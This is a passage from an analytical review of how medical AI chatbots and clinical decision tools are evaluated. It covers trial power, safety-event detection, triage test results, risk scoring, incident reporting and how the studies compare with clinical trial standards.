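
| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients per group | Patients per group, multiplied by 1.5 |
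|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group, which was enough to detect only the effect in the first row. Its best estimate is close to the effect in the second row. If the tool reduces failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about two times out of three. At the same enrollment rate, a trial big enough for the second row would take about 40 weeks, and one big enough for the third would take more than five years.

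Agweyu and colleagues estimated an average effect of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the same figures applied to all of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent 2,000 failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The trial did not settle whether the tool reduces failures, but the language model cost $0.04 per patient, so even a small benefit could justify the expense.

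The tool's effect on deaths and hospital admissions is even harder to measure. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool had one of these events, compared with 17 in the other group, for an odds ratio of 0.77 and a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. That range is compatible with the tool cutting the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubling them. The paper's abstract calls the tool "safe", as does University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. However, the paper's discussion warns against taking the lack of a difference as proof that the two groups were equally safe. The researchers considered a larger trial to measure serious events, but simulations suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

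By phoning patients, the trial found many more serious events than the earlier deployment study. It recorded 33 deaths and admissions among fewer than 10,000 patients, or 3.4 per 1,000, while staff in the deployment study filed 0.3 safety reports per 1,000 visits. The rates are not equivalent, since many admissions have nothing to do with a clinic's mistakes.

### Better notes, similar patients

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool had higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), their treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of their notes (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). These results come from a separate panel of raters and agree with those of the deployment study.

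The notes could have improved more than the care did, because the record system let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. The raters may therefore have been grading GPT-4o's writing in part. Agweyu and colleagues also checked specific practices, and most did not change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received an antibiotic with the tool and 79% without. Neither correct use of antibiotics (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55) nor new diagnoses of high blood pressure were more common with the tool. Some of these groups were small (the fever analysis had 315 patients), so moderate improvements are still possible.

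Clinicians also often disregarded good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%.

Another reason for the similar outcomes is that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. About 98% of the control group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer at Penda who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have sent the child home without AI Consult.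 If she is right, the tool could have greatly helped that child, but a missed defect might easily cause no symptoms by the phone call on day 14.

The trial found a modest saving on antibiotics. Spending averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it, an adjusted difference of $0.15 (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25). After subtracting $0.04 for the language model, the net saving is $0.11, which would come to $44,000 over 400,000 visits. This estimate leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial and tested several categories of drugs, so another trial should confirm the saving before a manager budgets for it.

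Patients in Kenya did not know whether their clinician had the tool, and their median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups.

### PreA and the patient's time

Patients in the trial of PreA, the chatbot that interviews people before they see a specialist, did know. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, analysed 2,069 patients of 111 specialists in 24 medical fields. All three primary endpoints favoured PreA.

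| Primary endpoint | PreA alone | Usual care | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | −28.7% (−34.8 to −22.7) |
| Doctors' rating of care coordination (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | +113.1% (107.4 to 118.7) |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | +16.0% (13.5 to 18.5) |

Basu points out that the percentages exaggerate the gains in the ratings. A rise of 1.96 points on a five-point scale is large, but the 113% figure depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the increase would be 268%.

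Specialists spent 0.25 minutes reading PreA's report, compared with 0.07 minutes on the usual referral, so the net time saving was about 1.1 minutes per patient. Each patient spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. This may be worthwhile in a crowded hospital where patients would otherwise sit waiting, but it increases the total time that people spend on the visit.

Patients who had help from staff did no better than those who used PreA alone, which suggests that most people who agree to use the chatbot can manage without their help. The result applies to patients aged 20 to 80 who could use a mobile phone, or whose relatives could.

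It is less clear whether PreA changed any medical decisions. Of the 72 specialists who found it useful for decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses. But the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments did not differ significantly between the groups, and a program trained to tell from patients' notes who had used PreA did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. It could equally mean that the suggestions had little influence, or that counting tests is too crude to detect whether doctors ordered the right ones.

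The chatbot's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in only a few per cent, but the doctors had often written nothing to compare. Even full agreement would not have shown that the diagnoses were correct.

### The public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used medical scenarios with answers set by doctors. Three doctors in the Oxford-led team wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on what the patient should do in each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might suspect. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine having the symptoms and randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the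 control group used a search engine or the National Health Service website.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Nearly half of the control group named a relevant condition, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group and the chatbot users chose the right action about equally often.

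In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their performance when tested alone. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people's first messages left out important details that a doctor would have asked for, and only seven of those people supplied more later. The models also suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were right, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right one. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

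The lack of a significant difference is more informative here than for treatment failure in Kenya, because right and wrong choices were both common. With 600 answers per group, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an increase of eight percentage points in how often people chose the right action. A large benefit from any of the three chatbots is therefore unlikely under these conditions.

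Those conditions were artificial. Participants worked from a written description and received £2.25, while someone with a real headache has more reason to keep asking questions but may be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The result still undermines the common shortcut of replacing human participants with software. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could have greatly overestimated how well it would work for real users before launching it.

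### Trials that stop before health

The Kenyan trial is unusual because its primary endpoint measured patient outcomes. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials (0.4% of all the studies). A review of randomised trials in digestive disease, summarised in KeAi's *clinical trials on ai language model use in digestive healthcare*, found that most took place at a single centre and only some used real patient data.

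A randomised trial doesn't necessarily measure an important outcome. The PreA trial measured time and opinions, the Oxford trial measured decisions about fictional illnesses, and the trials of AI scribes mainly measured time and burnout. Hospitals have good reasons to care about these things, but studies in medical journals can measure nothing further, just as studies in business journals can. Some clinical studies also have no comparison group. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), this was true of a clinic study of Google's AMIE, in which physicians watched every chat.

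Some chatbot trials measure symptoms. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial in which people with mental health problems who used a chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparator because people on it know they are getting nothing. The chatbot might have done no better than a sympathetic weekly phone call.

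Blood pressure is a more objective measure. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* reviewed nine studies, including some of chatbots that don't use language models, but only five reported blood pressure. In one, the KENPO-app trial, the upper reading fell from 138 to 135 with the chatbot (p = 0.02), but the result was not significantly different from the control group's. In another, patients with the chatbot were more likely than those with usual care to have their blood pressure under control after a year. Results were also mixed in a wider review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care*, in which chatbots improved patients' knowledge more reliably than their health.

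Measuring health doesn't always take tens of thousands of patients. Blood pressure in the KENPO-app trial had a standard deviation of about 13 points at the start. To detect a difference of 5 points between two groups, researchers would need

7.84 × (13² + 13²) / 5² ≈ 106

patients in each. Nearly every patient with high blood pressure contributes information to such a trial, whereas 98 out of 100 patients at Penda's clinics never had the event that the researchers were counting.

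AI Consult covers every illness a clinic sees, so, as Agweyu and colleagues argue, no measure for a single disease can capture its value. The trial could still have included one such measure. Researchers could have rechecked blood pressure after three months in adults who arrived with high readings, whether or not the clinician had diagnosed hypertension. A few hundred such patients would have been enough to learn whether better-rated treatment plans improved at least one condition.

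Researchers can also choose patients for whom serious events are common. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned randomised trial among people recovering from heart bypass surgery. Complications are far more common in these patients than treatment failure was in Nairobi, so researchers could use a much smaller trial to find out whether a chatbot prevents them.

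## How safety failures are defined, counted and reported

If a chatbot tells a man with worsening asthma to see a doctor within two days when he should go to an emergency department immediately, the advice is a wrong output, whatever he does next. If his wife overrules it and drives him to hospital in time, it is also a near miss. If he follows it and stops breathing that night, he suffers harm from delayed care. A chatbot can also harm people more directly, for example by recommending a drug that makes asthma worse.

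Harm is hardest to trace when people delay care or never seek it. If a man with asthma stays at home on a chatbot's advice and then has a severe attack, the hospital would record the attack but probably not the chatbot's role, and the chat might end with him saying thank you. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, gives a standard definition of an adverse event as harm that results from the management of a disease and not from the disease itself. A reviewer using this definition could easily leave out the man's case because the disease did the damage.

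In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), doctors watched live while 100 patients chatted with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (Mount Sinai, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for the public, on written cases.

| Study | Failures counted | Who looked | For how long | Cases |
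|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included Health's assistant | Wrong output, and risks visible in the chat | The company's clinicians | Seven weeks of chats | All clinical chats, number not given |
| ChatEHR | Wrong output | A language model | 12 weeks of chats | 719 summaries |
| Chatbot in Sichuan | None directly, only return visits | Researchers using hospital records | Two weeks after the visit | 17,676 visits |
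| AI Consult, deployment study | Wrong decisions, and harm that staff reported | Physicians reading notes, and clinic staff | Eight days, by phone | 39,849 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 |
| AI Consult, trial | Harm to patients | Research assistants by phone, then a panel of physicians | 14 days | 9,691 patients |
| AMIE | Danger signs during the chat | A physician watching live | The length of the chat | 100 patients |
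| ChatGPT Health | Wrong output | Researchers, using answers that physicians had agreed on | One reply | 960 replies |

None of these studies could count people who stayed away from care because of a chatbot. The Kenyan trial came closest because its follow-up phone calls could reach patients who got worse at home, but all of those patients had already come to a clinic. The Sichuan analysis covered only completed visits, so it would miss a patient who felt reassured by the chatbot and cancelled.

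### Scoring risks before launch

Managers often start with failure mode and effects analysis, which Included Health used before its pilot. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiation treatment, recommends bringing together people from different disciplines to think of ways the process could fail. The team then gives each failure three scores, which in *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024) run from 1 to 10. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

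risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

Confusingly, a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. The following scores are invented examples for a chatbot that answers patients' questions.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient with chest pain to rest at home | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| The same failure, when nurses read every chat the same day | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
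| Gives the wrong fasting instructions for a blood test | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

The team would deal with the chest pain failure first, then score it again once a safeguard is in place. Daily review by nurses cuts the score from 160 to 60, even though the chatbot gives the bad advice just as often. If the nurses stop after a seven-week pilot, the score goes back to 160.

The last two rows also show a weakness of the method, because a possible death and a wasted blood test get the same total. The scores are ranks, so multiplying them does not measure expected harm. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a detectability scale that runs from a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance of more than 1 in 5. The second chance is at least 2,000 times the first, but on a ten-point scale its score is only ten times as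 high. A sensible team will therefore look at every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total.

Teams also have to guess many of the scores. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted the method to discharge summaries that a language model wrote from records at Geneva University Hospitals. Eight experts listed 14 ways a summary can fail, with five-point scales for the three scores. Reviewers who applied the list to 36 summaries agreed more in the second round than in the first, so people can learn to score consistently. But the summaries covered only four patients, too few to estimate how often each failure occurs.

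Adversarial testing can find failures that nobody listed in advance. Before launch, testers try to provoke the chatbot into unsafe behaviour. A tester might play a patient who insists that their chest pain is only stress and doesn't want to hear about hospitals. One dangerous reply shows that a failure is possible, but not how often patients would encounter it, because testers choose their questions to cause trouble. For the same reason, 500 failed attempts to provoke the chatbot provide little evidence of how safely it would respond to the next 500 patients.

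### Guardrails and handing over to staff

After launch, companies rely on guardrails to pass risky conversations to staff. Because emergencies are rare, most alerts can be false even when a guardrail catches nearly every emergency. Suppose patients ask 10,000 questions, 100 of them about emergencies, and a guardrail catches 98 of those but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other questions. Staff will receive 1,088 alerts, of which 990 are false. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but would usually miss more emergencies.

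A guardrail can also trigger at the wrong times. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis line number to users at high risk of suicide. According to Mount Sinai, the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. Someone who counted only how often the alert appeared could have concluded that it worked.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected a confidence rating with each chatbot answer. The chatbots gave a high rating in 95.6% of 1,665 cases, including all 23 in which they rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. Hospital staff who reviewed only low-confidence answers would have missed all 23 errors.

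### The case for reviewing your own chatbot

Reading the transcripts avoids this problem, and the organisation that runs a chatbot is best placed to do it. Its clinicians can read a chat and ask an engineer to change the prompt the same day. Outside researchers first need permission to see the data, and by the time they publish, the company may have replaced the model.

The organisation can also read every chat, as Included Health did with its clinical chats. If a dangerous error occurs in one chat out of 1,000, an outside researcher with a random sample of 100 chats has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that reads 5,000 chats has a chance of more than 99%, provided its reviewers recognise the error.

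This is a good reason to want more self-review, including from companies whose published results deserve some suspicion. Self-review can't show what happened after the chat, however. Reviewers could see that the man with asthma got bad advice, but they would have to contact him to find out whether he followed it.

### How clinical researchers look for harm

Clinical researchers define harms in advance and check every patient for them. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, named liver problems as an outcome and planned for 1,250 patients who got the drug. The researchers expected about 16 of these patients to have liver problems, so they included patients who did not get the drug. They needed this comparison to tell whether 16 cases were normal or alarming.

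A chatbot study needs a comparison group because some people with worsening asthma will wait too long to seek care with or without AI.

Researchers can also look for harm in a random sample. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, includes the example of a Swedish study of hospital records. The researchers assumed that about 5% of admissions involved a preventable adverse event and calculated that they needed 2,000 randomly selected admissions to measure the rate to within one percentage point. A hospital could do the same for a chatbot by randomly selecting 2,000 of the chatbot's users and checking what care they received over the next month.

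Trials of risky treatments also have an independent monitoring board, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did. Its members don't work on the trial and can compare the groups while it is running. The researchers usually can't, because knowing the results so far might affect how they treat patients or judge events. A board also protects against researchers' wishful thinking about what caused a death.

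A stopping rule sets out, before a trial begins, what would make the board pause or end it. Suppose researchers can accept serious events in 1% of patients, and decide to pause if four of the first 100 have one. They will pause about 2% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and about 74% of the time if it is 5%. Pausing after three events would catch more of the dangerous tools, but it would also interrupt about 8% of the trials of acceptable ones.

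### A doctor watching every chat

Brodeur and colleagues studied AMIE from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent visit chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript.

During each chat, one of seven specially trained physicians watched the patient's screen over a video call. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data before continuing.

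The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they made remarks to patients three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. None of these counted as a safety stop, although at least the last involved an error by AMIE. The physicians also spoke to every patient straight after the chat and were supposed to correct any errors then, so they had little reason to interrupt over a mistake that could wait.

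The result is therefore good evidence that AMIE can be tested safely under close supervision, which was the purpose of the feasibility study. It is much weaker evidence that AMIE is safe on its own, because the clinic's staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care and the researchers had excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two of the 114 people who began a chat wanted help with these excluded subjects, even though the reasons recorded for their visits were different, and a public chatbot would have to handle such requests.

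After 50 chats, the team also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so each model handled about 50 of the 100 chats. The team expected only a minimal loss of performance.

Three doctors reviewed the patients' charts eight weeks after the visit, mainly to establish the correct diagnoses, which AMIE's list included in 90% of cases. They also checked on two patients who had missed their appointments and found that neither had been harmed as a result. For the other patients, the study's closest measure of later harm was a survey of the doctors who saw them. In one of the 44 surveys from doctors who had seen AMIE's transcript or summary, the doctor rated its effect as somewhat harmful, but the paper does not explain why.

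### What zero harms can show

If a study finds no harm in n cases, how high could the true rate be? Call the rate p. The chance that one case passes without harm is 1 − p, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run of n harmless cases would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

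For small rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The last column below applies each limit to a hypothetical chatbot with a million conversations.

| Cases without harm | 95% upper limit | Possible harms in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 30,000 |
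| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Up to 300 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be far lower, even zero. But a company that has seen 1,000 conversations without harm can't rule out 3,000 harms in its next million. AMIE had no stops in 100 chats, so the limit is 3% overall and about 6% for each of the two Gemini models. Someone who wants to be 99% sure can replace the 3 with 4.6, since ln(0.01) is −4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level, because a cautious researcher may not accept a 5% risk of being wrong about safety.

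The rule assumes that researchers would have noticed every harm. If they would notice only a share q of them, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × q)

With 1,000 cases and a method that finds half the harms, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. If staff hear about only one harm in 20, the limit is 6%. If researchers cannot find out what happened to patients, q is zero and the formula gives no limit. Because undetected harms are not counted, studies with the weakest detection methods can report the fewest harms.

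Clinical papers don't always report zero counts well either, though doing so takes only a sentence. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a small study of a medical device, gives an upper limit of 3/n for each complication that did not occur in the study and states that a zero count does not establish a true rate of zero. Readers can't calculate such a limit for Included Health's assistant because the company didn't publish the number of answers.

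### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

An average can also hide harm that researchers saw. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health shortly after its launch in January 2026 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians used guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. Each case had 16 versions, which produced 960 replies in total. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

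ChatGPT Health had to advise each patient to stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. It underestimated the urgency in 51.6% of its replies about emergencies, typically by advising patients to see a doctor within a day or two, an error that could kill someone. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that the chatbot's advice on the non-urgent cases was right only 35% of the time. Those errors are less dangerous, but they waste appointments.

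Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found in the released data that the 51.6% represents 33 of 64 replies. Only four of the 60 cases had "emergency department now" as the single correct answer. Two described asthma attacks and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. ChatGPT Health was right 80% of the time on the plain version of all 60 cases.

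Emergencies have little effect on average accuracy in this test. The 64 replies to emergencies make up under 7% of the 960 replies, and getting every one of them right would have raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Emergencies are probably rarer still among real users, so a chatbot could handle them badly and keep an excellent overall score.

But the 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures, and sixteen versions of one asthma case are not independent emergencies. The figure also leaves out strokes and severe allergic reactions, which Mount Sinai says the chatbot handled well, because neither was among the four cases. The test is better evidence that the chatbot has trouble with emergencies in which the danger isn't obvious yet. Sumant Ranji, a patient safety expert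 at the University of California, San Francisco, asks in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* whether the model had enough training on uncommon but dangerous conditions.

According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. The researchers had told the chatbot to pick one of four letters and not to ask questions. To find out how much these instructions mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the plain versions of the cases in four formats.

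| Format | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording, with a free reply | 35% |
| A patient's own words, with a free reply | 50% |
| A patient's own words, with a choice of four letters | 21% |

OpenAI's objection was reasonable, but the results don't clearly support it, because free replies to a patient's own words scored worst. Every free reply counted as a failure was classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, though many were more careful than that label suggests. For the patient with ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, getting medical care the same day, and going to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. A doctor could give the same advice over the phone. Whether it is a wrong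 output depends on what the patient does next, and the test ended after one reply.

The asthma case without test results is harder to dismiss. The six models mostly rated it as less urgent than an emergency in all four formats, as ChatGPT Health did in 15 of 16 versions. Either all these models underestimate this kind of attack, or the official answer is too strict for a patient who can still speak in full sentences. The physician who checked a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, while the three physicians at Mount Sinai had classified the case as an emergency. Ramaswamy points out that ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma scenario and still advised waiting, which is hard to defend under either standard.

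A better test would include many more emergencies. About 100 different ones would let researchers estimate the failure rate to within ten percentage points. Researchers could also script the patient's answers so that the chatbot can ask questions. Even the lowest failure rate in the table, 17%, could affect many people. Mount Sinai cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million daily users. If one in 1,000 described an emergency and the chatbot underestimated 17% of those emergencies, 6,800 people a day would get advice that dangerously understated the urgency.

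### Why incident reports miss AI

Hospitals have systems in which staff report errors and injuries. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) explain why waiting for such reports doesn't work well for AI. Patients and their families are often the first to notice that something has gone wrong, but they usually can't see that the hospital used AI. Staff may not know either, since vendors add AI to software that people already use.

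Suppose an AI summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient gets a rash. A nurse would probably report that the patient received the wrong drug. The hospital would file this under medication errors and perhaps remind the doctor to check allergies. Nobody would look at the summary, and the AI might leave out the next patient's allergy too.

Joyce and colleagues also mention errors that an AI tool makes consistently, which staff may not recognise as errors. Software updates can introduce new errors without anyone in the clinic noticing. People who trust a tool may blame themselves when it misleads them. The white paper draws on a workshop and on conversations with hospitals, developers and regulators, so it gives plausible reasons why errors go unreported but does not measure how many do.

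Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded, because a doctor who spots a mistake in an AI draft will normally just correct it. Reports of near misses are also the most useful, since near misses are more common than injuries and give a hospital time to act. In the 1930s, the industrial safety researcher Herbert Heinrich estimated that there were 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU* cautions that this was only an estimate, and nobody knows the ratio for chatbots. If it is even roughly similar, hospitals that record near misses could learn about a fault long before it seriously injures anyone.

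Duke's health system has added a checkbox for AI to its ordinary incident form. When someone ticks it, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the AI governance team join the usual investigation. They record how severe the event was, what caused it and whether it could have caused harm, even if it didn't. Duke then tracks the number of these reports by tool and location. This takes staff almost no extra time, but it only works if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. In the penicillin example, the nurse would leave the box empty. The hospital could solve this by having the medical record system tick the box automatically whenever staff had read something AI wrote about that patient.

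Better reporting would still not show how often a tool causes harm. If reports about a tool double, the tool may have become more dangerous or staff may have become better at reporting. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance for drugs advises against using voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is. The twelve safety reports from almost 40,000 visits in the Kenyan deployment study are therefore worth investigating individually, but they are nearly useless as a measure of safety.

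In a July 2026 commentary, the US National Academy of Medicine reviewed the patient safety strategies of six countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia. All six predate the widespread use of generative AI, and none addresses its risks.

Hospital reporting doesn't cover people who use a chatbot at home. The patient safety organisation ECRI put AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026, and Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, not products designed for health. The ranking reflects ECRI's judgement of the danger and doesn't measure how many people have been hurt. Emergency departments could start to find out by asking arriving patients whether they consulted a chatbot first and what it told them to do.

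## How the studies measure up to clinical trial standards

Missed harms are only one way in which a study of a medical chatbot can fall short of a clinical trial. The table below grades 14 of the main studies on six points, under these rules:

- The comparator is whatever people without the tool had during the same study.
- Randomisation counts only if chance decided who got the tool, or who read which story. The table names the people or visits that the researchers randomised.
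- An endpoint counts as named in advance if the researchers fixed a specific main result before they started. "Vague" means that the registered wording would fit many results.
- The highest level is the top level of the outcome ladder that the researchers measured directly. Return visits don't count as health, and harm counts only if researchers checked every patient for it.
- Independence is "none" if the tool's maker carried out or paid for the study, and "partial" if the maker supplied data, access or some of the authors.
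- Follow-up is how long researchers tracked each patient, or each clinician in studies of clinicians' work.

A question mark means that the point remains unchecked, which is different from a failing grade.

| Study | Comparator | Randomised | Endpoint named in advance | Highest level | Independence | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included Health's pilot | Unidentified group, for patient experience only | ? | ? | Quality of decisions | None | The chat |
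| ChatEHR at Stanford | None | No | ? | Quality of decisions | None | 12 weeks, clinicians |
| Scout at Duke | None | No | ? | Opinion | None | Up to 11 months, clinicians |
| Vignettes at Johns Hopkins | Same story without AI | Clinicians | ? | Opinion | No product involved | None |
| Audit of ERNIE Bot | Primary care doctors | No | ? | Quality of decisions | ? | One consultation |
| Chinese medical platform | Fixed text | Doctors | ? | Opinion | Partial | Two weeks, doctors |
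| Chatbot in Sichuan | Visits without a link | Doctors and bookings | Vague | Work done | Partial | Two weeks, patients |
| Scribe in six hospitals | Physicians still waiting | No | ? | Work done | Partial | About five months on average, physicians |
| AI Consult, deployment study | Same records, tool silent | Clinicians | ? | Patient health | None | Eight days, patients |
| AI Consult, trial | Same records, no tool | Clinicians | Yes | Harm | Partial | 14 days, patients |
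| PreA | Usual care | Patients | Yes, three | Work done | None | The visit |
| Scribes at UCLA | Usual notes | Physicians | Yes | Work done | ? | Two months, physicians |
| Scribe in Wisconsin | Practitioners still waiting | Order of access | Yes, two | Quality of decisions (accuracy of notes) | Full | 24 weeks, practitioners |
| Chatbots for the British public | Whatever people normally use | Participants | ? | Quality of decisions | ? | One session |

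### Clinicians for months, patients for days

The last five rows are clinical trials, and the other nine studies come from business schools, economists and the organisations that run the tools. The two groups differ more clearly in whether they name an endpoint than in whether they randomise. All four studies with a clearly named endpoint are clinical trials, while four of the other nine studies used randomisation.

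Many of the question marks reflect different reporting habits. Agweyu and colleagues print their registry number in the abstract of the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, so readers can easily look up the plan. The abstract of the Chinese platform experiment lists its funders but no registration. Hou and colleagues also withhold the platform's name under a non-disclosure agreement, which makes the data hard for others to check. The first page of the six-hospital scribe study gives two ethics approval numbers but no registry number.

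In these 14 studies, researchers tracked some clinicians for more than a year but no patients for more than two weeks (last column). Clinicians are easier to follow because they log in to the hospital's software every day, whereas someone has to phone a patient. Two weeks is long enough to notice a chest infection that got worse, but a cancer that a chatbot dismissed as back pain would probably still be undiagnosed.

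The clinical trials did not measure patients' health much more often than the business studies did. Only the two studies of AI Consult measured it, and both took place in the same clinics in Nairobi.

The Kenyan trial has the best grades overall, but it departs from the standard in places. Two of its authors hold stock options in Penda Health, which developed AI Consult. The trial reports an intention-to-treat analysis but left out 306 visits in which clinicians from both groups saw the same patient, and 254 in which several clinicians from one group did. According to the methods section, visits involving both groups were kept in the analysis, but the paper's flow diagram shows them as excluded. At the overall failure rate of 2.1%, the 560 missing visits would add about 12 treatment failures to the 196 analysed. That would hardly change the result, unless patients who needed a second clinician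 were much sicker than the rest. A software error also temporarily gave some control clinicians the tool, which affected 45 visits.

Readers know about these problems because researchers running clinical trials have to account for every patient and every departure from the plan. Similar problems must have occurred in the other deployments, but nobody can count them without a published plan.

### What the systematic reviews searched

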